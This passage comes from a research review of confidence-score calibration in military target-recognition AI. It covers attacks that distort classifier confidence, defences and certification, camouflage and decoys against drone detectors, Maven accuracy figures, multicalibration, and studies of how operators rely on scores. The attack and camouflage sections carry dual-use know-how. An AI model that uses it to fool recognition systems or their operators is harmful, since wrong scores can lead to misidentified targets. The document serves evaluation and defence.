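Tampering detectors also did worse on these attacks. On CIFAR-100, three detectors had AUROC values of 0.90 to 1.00 for an ordinary label-changing attack, but 0.54 to 0.90 for the underconfidence attack. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each answer barely changed, so showing them to an operator would probably not reveal the attack.

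### How far defences helped

Obadinma and colleagues tested existing corrections and defences, plus two of their own, against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
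| Training on label-changing attacks | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA, which adjusts the model's outputs | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

The two corrections that scored best on clean images gave no protection. Compression scaling, one of the new methods, did best here and in most of the other tests. On Caltech-101, the other set of photographs, it kept ECE below 0.07 for both models.

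However, compression scaling moves low scores into a higher, narrower range, on the assumption that an accurate model should rarely be unsure. In haze, a low score may be justified, and raising it would add to the overconfidence that distribution shift already causes. Obadinma and colleagues did not test that combination.

Using an ensemble gave partial protection. A direct underconfidence attack raised the Vision Transformer's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.064 to 0.572. When Obadinma and colleagues used attacks designed for the Vision Transformer on an ensemble that averaged it with a ResNet, ECE rose from 0.028 to no more than 0.091. But the ensemble's average confidence score fell from 92% to 71% or lower. Accuracy must have fallen too for ECE to stay so small, so the attacks had begun to change the predicted labels.

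### Near-certain scores far from the training data

An adversary may not need to alter a familiar image, because many networks give very high scores to inputs unlike their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

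A network built from such units divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit changes linearly with the input. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and softmax pushes the top score towards 100%.

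Suppose the logits for tank, truck and car grow by 0.4, 0.2 and 0 per unit of distance. At 10 units they are 4, 2 and 0, and the score for tank is 87%. The score rises to 98.2% at 20 units and 99.995% at 50 units. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the logits, so the same scores appear at twice the distance.

The proof doesn't strictly apply to images, because a pixel can't be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. On each of four datasets, the networks still gave scores above 95% to at least 98.7% of these images.

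They proposed training the network to divide its score evenly among the classes on noise images, including ones altered to raise the score. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, this cut the average top score on such altered noise from 100% to 11%, close to the 10% of an even split, and accuracy did not fall. But on photographs of other kinds of object, the average top score was still 76%. Inkawhich's radar classifier had the same weakness with new vehicle types.

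Later designs guarantee lower scores far from the training data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) describes a model whose scores become nearly equal across classes there. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) add a "none of these" class whose logit grows with the square of the network's internal values, while the other logits grow only in proportion to them. If that logit is 1 at 10 units in the example above, it is 25 at 50 units. The score for tank then falls from 83% to under 1%.

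Rashid and colleagues also note that some networks avoid the extreme case because they rescale their internal values to a standard size, which keeps the logits bounded. Vision Transformers do this. But a bounded logit can still be large enough to produce a score of 99%, and guarantees about very distant inputs offer little assurance about a tractor under camouflage netting.

### Can a developer guarantee a limit?

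Certification is a calculation that proves how far any change below a certain size can move a model's output. It is attractive because defences that merely pass today's tests can fail against tomorrow's attacks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks. They then combined an ordinary classifier with a second network that estimates the probability, a, that an image is of a familiar kind:

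score of class k = a × (classifier's score for k) + (1 − a) / K

Suppose there are ten classes, and the calculation proves that no allowed change to an unfamiliar image can raise *a* above 0.3. The final score then can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37, even if the attacker pushes the classifier's own score to 100%. The guarantee covers only unfamiliar images, so it would not protect the score of an altered image of a known tank.

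Emde and colleagues calculated a range for each confidence score under attack, using familiar images, then looked for the combination of scores with the highest calibration error. This is easy for the Brier score, because the worst case gives every right answer its lowest possible confidence score and every wrong answer its highest. For ECE they had to use an approximate search, so the true worst-case error may be higher than their figure.

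On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.9% for very small changes to the image and 56.4% for changes equivalent to shifting every colour value by about five levels out of 255. Training against calibration attacks reduced the 56.4% to 47.1%, which is still far too high to reassure an operator. The method also ran each image through the network 100,000 times with random noise added, which would take almost an hour per image on a drone that processes 30 frames a second.

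*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) uses less computation to estimate a limit on the gap between score and accuracy under attack, for each group of similar scores. The limit is the sum of the gap measured on clean images, a margin for chance, and the most that an attack should be able to move the scores. If the measured gap is 0.05, the margin for 200 cases is 0.10, and an attack could move the scores by 0.20, the limit is 0.35. Alerts scored 90% might then be right only 55% of the time.

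On familiar medical images, the actual gap stayed within the limit for 90% to 99% of the groups. With a ResNet on shifted data, that fell to between 23% and 57%. The method also doesn't prove that the limit will hold. It uses the slope of the score at the original image to estimate how far the score could move, and its margin for chance doesn't properly account for attacks that change labels. Fillioux and colleagues call it an exploratory first step.

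### Camouflage and decoys

An opponent can rarely alter the pixels in a drone's camera directly, but can change what the camera films. Patterns on physical objects have confused detectors, mostly in small tests. In *ARMOR* (2026), a physical patch was nearly as effective against an aerial detector as the digital version. An undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01, while a detector trained with the proposed defence kept a confidence of 0.75. The researchers tested motion blur only on palm-sized cars. In those tests, the defended detector resisted attacks but did worse than ordinary detectors when there was no attack.

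*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18-scale model car. These rates were lower than in simulation because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success with projected images and 3D-printed scenes, but on very few images. An attack counted as successful if the score fell below a cutoff, set at 0.806 in one test. Some vehicles counted as hidden may have scored as high as 0.7, and a display with a lower cutoff would still have shown them.

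Camouflage that works completely makes the detector miss the vehicle, which calibration measured on the remaining alerts won't reveal.

Decoys can make a confidence score too high. Suppose 100 objects in an area get a score of 90%, and 90 of them are real tanks. If the opponent adds 60 decoys that get the same score, only 90 of 160 alerts are right, or 56%. The decoys needn't exploit any flaw in the network, since they only have to look like tanks. They also make the usual correction for changed base rates fail, because the system counts each decoy as another target.

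Both methods are in use in Ukraine. *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple) reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles in bold stripes that could hide them from Ukrainian drones, though AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. That seems likely, since developers can add pictures of the pattern to their training data. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins that software could mistake for soldiers, which would waste ammunition. There appears to be no public data on how often either method works or what scores the drones' software gave.

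### Would an operator notice?

People often aren't fooled by the inputs that fool software. Someone who looks at random noise won't see a tank, and pixel changes too small to notice won't make a truck look like anything else. *VFACamou* (2026) says that people easily notice camouflage designed to fool software, which makes it hard to use in practice, and proposes patterns that blend in better.

But this protection depends on the operator looking at the image. If the display shows only "tank, 90%", the operator has nothing to check the score against. An image may not help much either if the object is a few warm pixels in an infrared frame.

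An operator may also use the score to choose which answers to review. Suppose they review only answers scored below 90%. Under the overconfidence attack on the ResNet, the average score was 99.6%, so at most 4% of the answers could have scored below 90%, although 12% were wrong. Most of the errors would have gone unreviewed. An underconfidence attack would instead send nearly every answer to the operator, who might not have time to check them all.

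Some deception works on people as well. Ukrainian drone operators have found dummy launchers placed in plain view near much better-hidden real ones, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. Checking an alert against other intelligence helps only if the opponent hasn't planted false evidence in that intelligence too. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk because Russian forces were listening.

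An operator is a better defence against manipulated scores if the score doesn't control what they see. A unit could have someone examine the full image for a random sample of alerts, whatever their scores, and for some areas where the system reported nothing. An attacker who can change the scores still can't choose which images are sampled.

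## Can good average calibration hide bad scores in some conditions?

Yes. Suppose a system gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.80, and 800 of them are right. The scores look perfectly calibrated until a tester separates day from night:

| Condition | Detections scored 0.80 | Right | Share right | Gap (share right minus score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 700 | 87.5% | +7.5 points |
| Night | 200 | 100 | 50% | −30 points |
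| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

Every detection has a score of 80%. By day, 60 more detections are right than that score implies, and by night 60 fewer, so the errors cancel and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But at night, a detection shown to the operator as 80% is right only about half the time. Temperature scaling can't fix this, and neither can any other correction based on the score alone, because day and night detections have the same score.

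The average also depends on the mix of conditions. If the unit starts flying mostly at night, and 60% of detections now come from those flights, only 65% of all detections scored 0.80 will be right. The system will look overconfident by 15 points, although its performance by day and by night hasn't changed.

### Which conditions matter for sensors

Light, weather, range, viewing angle, terrain, concealment, sensor type and object type can all change how much a sensor picks up about an object. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) gives two examples for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Raindrops and wet roads disturb the returning light, and a distant object returns fewer points. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they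 are still camouflaged.

Lower accuracy in bad conditions would not mislead operators if the confidence scores fell with it, but whether they do depends on the model. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the Faster R-CNN detector had an ECE of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain, while YOLO-family detectors had a low ECE in both clear and bad weather.

A test set with few bad-weather images can hide a large calibration error on those images. In the cloud tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the satellite-trained encoders rose from 0.034 on clear images to 0.400 on cloudy ones. If 5% of a test set were cloudy, a model with those two values would have an overall ECE of at most 0.052, which most buyers would probably accept.

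### The Maven figures

Maven, the US targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time overall. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in March 2026. Other accounts of the Bloomberg report say that the comparison was about recognising tanks and that the lowest figure was for snow, so "objects" may be too broad.

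Maven's overall accuracy of 60% hides the difference between conditions. If a fifth of the cases were in bad conditions and Maven got 30% of those right, it would have got 67.5% of the others right. A display that showed 60% everywhere would be 7.5 points too low in good conditions and 30 points too high in bad ones. The published figures cover only accuracy, so it's unknown whether Maven's confidence scores fell in bad weather.

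There appears to be no newer public accuracy figure. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, higher figure of about 80%, a week into the first combat trials. The tests may have used different objects and images, so the difference doesn't show that the system got worse. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven now has more than 179 data feeds and can process 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before language models were added. Its source, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that the ability to cross-check targets is eroding. That makes the lack of current figures by condition more serious.

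### Multicalibration

A model is multicalibrated if its scores are right within each of many groups, as well as on average. For every group g and score p,

P(correct | score = p and the case is in g) = p

In practice, developers allow a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, so one detection can count as both "night" and "long range". A group can be defined by anything recorded about a case, even how confident the operator was before seeing the score.

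Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea to make predictions about people fairer. They were concerned that a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low score, which would be right on average and wrong for those who would repay. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a score for every case. The original version starts everyone at 0.5, but developers can start from a trained model's scores.
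2. Take one group and one score level, such as night detections scored 0.80, and compare the average score with the share that are right. Skip it if it holds too few cases.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift every score in that group and level by the gap.
4. Repeat for the other groups and levels, using the new scores, until no large gap remains.

Suppose the 1,000 detections also differ in range. The algorithm corrects for light first and then for range:

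| Condition | Detections | Share right | Original score | After correcting for light | After correcting for range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, short range | 600 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Day, long range | 200 | 65% | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| Night, short range | 100 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Night, long range | 100 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The algorithm found the "night, long range" group without the developer naming it, because after the first correction the night detections had their own score level. With real data, different kinds of case often end up at the same score level, and one correction can miscalibrate another group, so the algorithm has to keep checking.

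Shifting n scores to close a gap of d lowers the total squared error by n × d², so the night correction lowers it by 200 × 0.3² = 18. The total can't fall below zero, so the number of large corrections is limited.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved how many labelled cases are enough. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 100 roughly doubles the number of cases. But halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real system may need far fewer cases.

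### When does it beat ordinary calibration?

The evidence is mixed, and very little of it involves sensors. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 groups in each dataset. On tabular data, the algorithms did not significantly improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks, which were already fairly well calibrated in every group.

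It helped more with images and text. The 2017 algorithm improved the worst group's calibration in five of six tests. For a Vision Transformer that classified images of lymph-node tissue, the worst group's calibration error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression, which ignores groups, also helped in four of the six tests. On a text classifier, it cut the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the 2017 algorithm cut it to 0.043. Ordinary calibration can help the worst group when most groups' scores are wrong in the same direction. It can't fix the day and night example, where the same score is too high for one group and too low for the other.

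Multicalibration also uses up labelled data that could have trained the model. On a set of mortgage records, Hansen and colleagues got the best result for the worst group by holding back 40% of the training data, but accuracy fell by about two points. Reusing the training data for the correction sometimes worked and sometimes made results for the worst group much worse. The algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings. To avoid fitting chance patterns, Hansen and colleagues used only groups that made up more than 0.5% of a dataset, but 0.5% of a 2,000-case dataset is only 10 cases.

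In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report better results from a method of the same name that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Many of Meta's engineers struggled to define groups, so the method needs only a list of recorded features. It gives these features and the model's current score to a set of decision trees, which find where the scores are wrong so that they can be corrected. It repeats this with the corrected scores until results on separate data stop improving.

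On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of group miscalibration by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the 2017 algorithm. Tax and colleagues say this contradicts Hansen's finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. MCGrad's improvement was only 3% on the smallest dataset, with 11,079 cases, and 93% on one with 3.2 million. (The measure reflects how strong the evidence of a gap is, as well as its size, so large datasets also have more to improve.)

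A military developer is much more likely to have 11,000 labelled detections than 3 million. MCGrad also handles only yes-or-no predictions, and Tax and colleagues did not test it on images. They warn that MCGrad can make scores worse when conditions change after fitting. At Meta, ECE fell for 86% of models, but rose by at least 8% for the worst tenth in one period and by at least 26% in another. Some of these worst-affected models had clearly been trained and tested on different populations.

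### Finding hidden differences without naming the groups

A developer may not know which conditions to check. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) introduces a way to estimate the grouping loss, which measures how much the hit rate varies among cases with the same score. For the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between each case's true chance of being right and the overall hit rate for cases with the same score.

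In the day and night example, calibration error is zero, and splitting by light gives a grouping loss of

0.8 × 0.075² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.0225

The square root is 0.15, so the hit rate typically differs from the score by about 15 points. Splitting by range as well raises the estimate to 0.044, a typical difference of about 21 points. Any split gives only a lower limit, because there may be further differences within each part.

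For each score bin, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use half of the answers to train a decision tree that separates answers that are often right from those that are often wrong, based on the network's internal values. They measure each group's hit rate on the other half, so that chance patterns in the training half don't inflate the difference between groups. They then subtract the variation expected from chance and from the width of the bin.

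In tests, 15 image classifiers showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They showed much more on distorted photographs and on a set of 30,000 pictures that included paintings, toys and origami. Isotonic regression calibrated a ConvNeXt model on the 30,000 pictures as a whole but did not reduce its grouping loss. The model was strongly overconfident on one part of the set and underconfident on the other.

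This makes the method a useful warning for recognition systems, which often process unfamiliar images. But it doesn't show which condition is responsible. To find that out, Perez-Lebel and colleagues had to look at the pictures, and the split seemed to follow how realistic they were or what kind of artwork they showed. An analyst could inspect radar images the same way, but would still need labelled examples from the new conditions.

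### Too many conditions and too few labels

Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three ranges, three angles, two sensors, four terrains and five object types make 4,320 combinations. A set of 10,000 labelled detections would average about two per combination, and many of the rare combinations would have none. Even a single score level can need nearly 200 detections to reveal a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

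Even one condition can be hard to test. The lidar study used nuScenes, a large public driving dataset whose validation set has only 24 daylight scenes with rain. The labels don't separate falling rain from a wet road. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so a difference in calibration between them might have little to do with rain.

Developers can fit a separate correction for each condition when they have plenty of cases from each. Suppose they have only ten night-time detections in fog with a score of 0.80, and three are correct. The corrected score would be 0.30, but the true share of correct detections could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. Even an accurate correction wouldn't restore the accuracy the detector loses in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the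 scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

**A pooled estimate** combines data from one condition with data from similar conditions. Suppose 3 of 10 fog detections at that score are right, and so are half of all night detections. If a developer counts the night rate as 20 extra cases, 10 of them right, the estimate for fog becomes (3 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 43%. With 200 real fog cases and 60 right, it would be 32%, because the night rate matters less as fog data accumulate.

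Pooling can also estimate scores for combinations of conditions that have no labelled cases. In the table above, night lowers the odds of a right answer at short range from 19:1 to 7:3, which is about an eighth of the daytime odds. If "night, long range" had no labelled cases, applying the same reduction to the long-range daytime odds would give a score of 0.19. That is 11 points below the true rate of 30%, while the original score of 0.80 was 50 points above it. For the seven kinds of condition, this approach needs 17 fitted adjustments instead of 4,320 separate rates. It fails when conditions interact strongly. For example, darkness may hurt an ordinary camera and help a thermal one, so a single adjustment for night would be wrong for both.

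Cheaper labels may also help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found that weak labels, which give only partial information about the right answer, could improve the confidence scores of models trained on clean labels. Its tests used tables, photographs of faces and online comments, so the benefit for sensor data is unproven.

**Marking a condition as untested** is the safest choice when there are almost no labelled cases and no similar condition whose data could be used. The display could show "tank, no tested score for snow at night" instead of "tank, 80%", since the 80% is based on other conditions. The system can usually get the time, range and angle from the aircraft's records, and the weather from a forecast or another sensor. It can't mark conditions that nobody records, such as a new kind of camouflage, so some untested cases will still appear with an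 ordinary score.

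## What do people do when the score is wrong?

Most people act on a wrong confidence score as if it were right. If the score is too high, they accept more of the system's wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance. If the score is too low, they reject more of the system's correct answers, which is called underreliance. Few people notice the fault on their own, and those who learn of it may start rejecting correct answers too. Most of the direct evidence comes from online experiments with volunteers. The two military studies described below tested soldiers and cadets, but neither deliberately showed them wrong scores.

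A wrong score can change a decision even if the operator also looks at the image. Suppose tanks and trucks are equally common, and an operator looking at a blurred vehicle thinks there is a 70% chance that it is a truck. The system reports "tank, 90%". If the two judgments come from independent evidence, the operator can multiply the system's odds of 9:1 for a tank by their own odds of 3:7 to get 27:7, a 79% chance of a tank. But if answers with this score are right only 60% of the time, the system's odds should have been 3:2. The combined odds are then 9:14, a 39% chance of a tank. The operator would conclude that the vehicle is probably a tank when it is more likely a truck, despite combining the odds correctly.

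### What a ten-point error costs

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone got about 65% right.

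In the first experiment, participants did ten practice photographs and then 30 more, with no feedback. In the second, the researchers first told each group whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also got feedback during the ten practice photographs, but not during the 30 that followed. In the table, the misuse rate measures how often participants followed wrong advice, and the disuse rate measures how often they rejected right advice.

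| Average score | Warning and feedback? | Noticed the fault | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | no fault | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | no fault | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

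Without a warning, the overconfident AI raised the misuse rate from 28% to 41%. People were still more accurate with it than alone, but by 7.2 points instead of 11.9. Over 30 photographs, that is about two extra right answers instead of three and a half. The underconfident AI reduced the gain by about as much, because people rejected more of its good advice.

Li and colleagues also estimated where the 4.7-point loss came from. More misuse lowered the gain by 6.2 points, while a greater willingness to adopt advice in general raised it by 2.9. The remaining 1.3-point loss could be due to chance. This breakdown is less certain than the total loss, because the researchers controlled the scores but not how people responded to them.

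Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the fault, but they had little chance to. An AI that is right 70% of the time makes about three mistakes in ten practice photographs. If its 80% scores were accurate, it would make about two, and even then it would make three or more in about a third of practice sessions. Without feedback, participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own guesses.

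### Why the warning didn't help

The warning and feedback raised detection of overconfidence to 74% and reduced the misuse rate from 41% to 32%. But the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy, 8.0 points, was not significantly different from the 7.2 points without a warning. People's average rating of their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the AI was as accurate as before. (The comparison is slightly weaker than those within each experiment, because Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately.)

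They suggest that people judge an AI much as they judge a colleague, and see overconfidence as arrogance. The warning's wording may also have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have corrected the scores twice as much as necessary. A warning that gave the real gap might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

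### Can people learn to correct the score?

People can learn to correct a score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's confidence score and its answer about which colour had the most dots. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help participants judge the answer.

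People working with an overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right. By the last ten of 50 rounds, that had fallen to 19%. Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, about the same as in the group whose AI was not overconfident.

Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a formula:

log-odds of expected accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the score

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. The formula has the same form as Platt scaling, so the participants were roughly doing in their heads what a developer does with a calibration set. After each answer, b changes in proportion to the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the accuracy the person expected.

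The average starting values were about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. Someone with those values who sees a score of 90% expects the AI to be right 89% of the time. A wrong answer differs from that expectation by 0.89, and a right one by 0.11. If the person learns at the same rate from both, a mistake changes their trust about eight times as much as a success.

This experiment made learning unusually easy, under conditions that few recognition systems in the field will combine. The AI's scores were too high by nearly 20 points on average. Half its answers were wrong, so people saw many mistakes. The scores also separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time.

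Learning was much harder in another group, where higher scores meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Maximum miscalibration attacks, which lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong ones, would show an operator a similar pattern.

Without feedback, people seem to judge advice more by how confident it sounds. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI labelled its confidence high, medium or low. When right answers had a high label and wrong ones a low label, people's accuracy rose by 20 points after they saw the advice. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

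Participants rated advice with fitting labels only slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). The difference between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was much larger (2.48 versus 1.87).

Fregosi and colleagues call a single answer miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated system gives some such answers, since one in ten of the answers it scores at 90% is wrong. The experiment therefore shows how much harm a misleading label can do, but not how much a given calibration error would do.

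### Does a different display help?

Showing confidence scores can change how much people trust an AI's answers without improving their decisions. Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people were more likely to follow an AI when its score was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. But showing the scores did not improve their decisions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute this to people struggling with the same cases as the AI. If the AI and the person are each right 55% of the time on the AI's low-scoring cases, rejecting the AI's advice gains nothing on average.

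In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), members of the public screened 15 skin images for cancer with advice from an AI that was right on 12 of them. One group saw no confidence score, and the others saw an uncorrected percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency ("nine in ten similar cases"). The calibrated percentage had no significant benefit over the uncorrected one. The frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI and made them less likely to stick to their first opinion.

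The calibrated and uncalibrated percentages may have been too similar for people to respond to them differently. Calibration lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.11 to 0.06, but this was measured on only 50 images, so part of the difference could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group that saw an uncalibrated score as a frequency. A frequency is a more definite claim about past cases than a percentage, so showing a wrong score as a frequency could make people trust it more.

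Words can mislead people just as numbers can. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of a vision-language model choosing puzzle pieces on a human partner's instructions. In most versions, participants could not see the pieces and had to decide from the model's message whether to accept its choice. With the model's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, plus an expression of doubt on choices they knew were wrong, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong choices but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

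In real use, no one knows in advance which of a system's choices are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues instead placed the expressions of doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions. That uncertainty barely separated right from wrong choices, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A developer who adds "I'm not sure" to a system's messages therefore needs to test whether it appears where the system is more likely to be wrong, just as they would test a numerical score.

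### Soldiers with a displayed threat estimate

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes how US Army researchers tested a displayed score on soldiers in virtual reality. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part, and the analysis covers 29 of them. An armed figure walked towards them down a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. They had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friendly or enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

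The display drew a box around the figure. In two of the three conditions, it also showed a threat estimate from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

There was little evidence that the estimate changed soldiers' overall error rate, but it did seem to change which mistakes they made. The table compares the plain box with the dots for figures whose camouflage was entirely friendly or entirely enemy.

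| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When the display showed only the box, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy", which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. When it also showed an estimate, soldiers lost that caution for distant figures. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted their own eyes when they could see the target well and relied more on the estimate when they couldn't.

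The increase from 18% to 33% is uncertain because the plausible ranges overlap (6% to 34% and 20% to 47%). If real, it is worrying because a wrong "enemy" answer could mean shooting a friendly soldier. The increase also occurred where recognition software is likely to be least reliable. Gardony and colleagues did not compare calibrated with miscalibrated estimates, so the experiment can't show how much worse an overconfident estimate would have been.

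### Cadets with advice but no score

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested advice without a numerical score. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. After seeing the advice, they could change their answer.

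In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and the public 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI. The two groups rejected right advice at similar rates, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues point out that some of those people may have been sure of their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

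Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the study can't separate training from other differences. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. Adjusting for practice results may not fully remove that difference. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI.

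Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well tested" sources were no more accurate than the others. They treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were relying on a description that did not predict accuracy. A confidence score that was too high might well influence them in the same way.

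A developer might inflate the scores because both groups rejected right advice so often, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions, which could happen if people give good advice too little weight. In the city-photograph experiment, however, people shown inflated scores adopted more advice but gained less accuracy. Operators who discovered the inflation might also start to reject good alerts, as people did after the warning.

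### Time pressure, rare errors and feedback

**Time pressure** gives operators less time to check a score against the image. None of these experiments varied time pressure alone, but the Army study gives some indication of its effect. In an earlier version of the task, soldiers averaged 15.7 seconds to answer. After the researchers shortened the longer starting distance, added points and introduced a small chance that a trial would end early, the average fell to 3.3 seconds. A walking figure covers only a few metres in that time, so soldiers often acted before the threat estimate had improved much. If operators have to decide early, testers need to check the calibration of the early scores.

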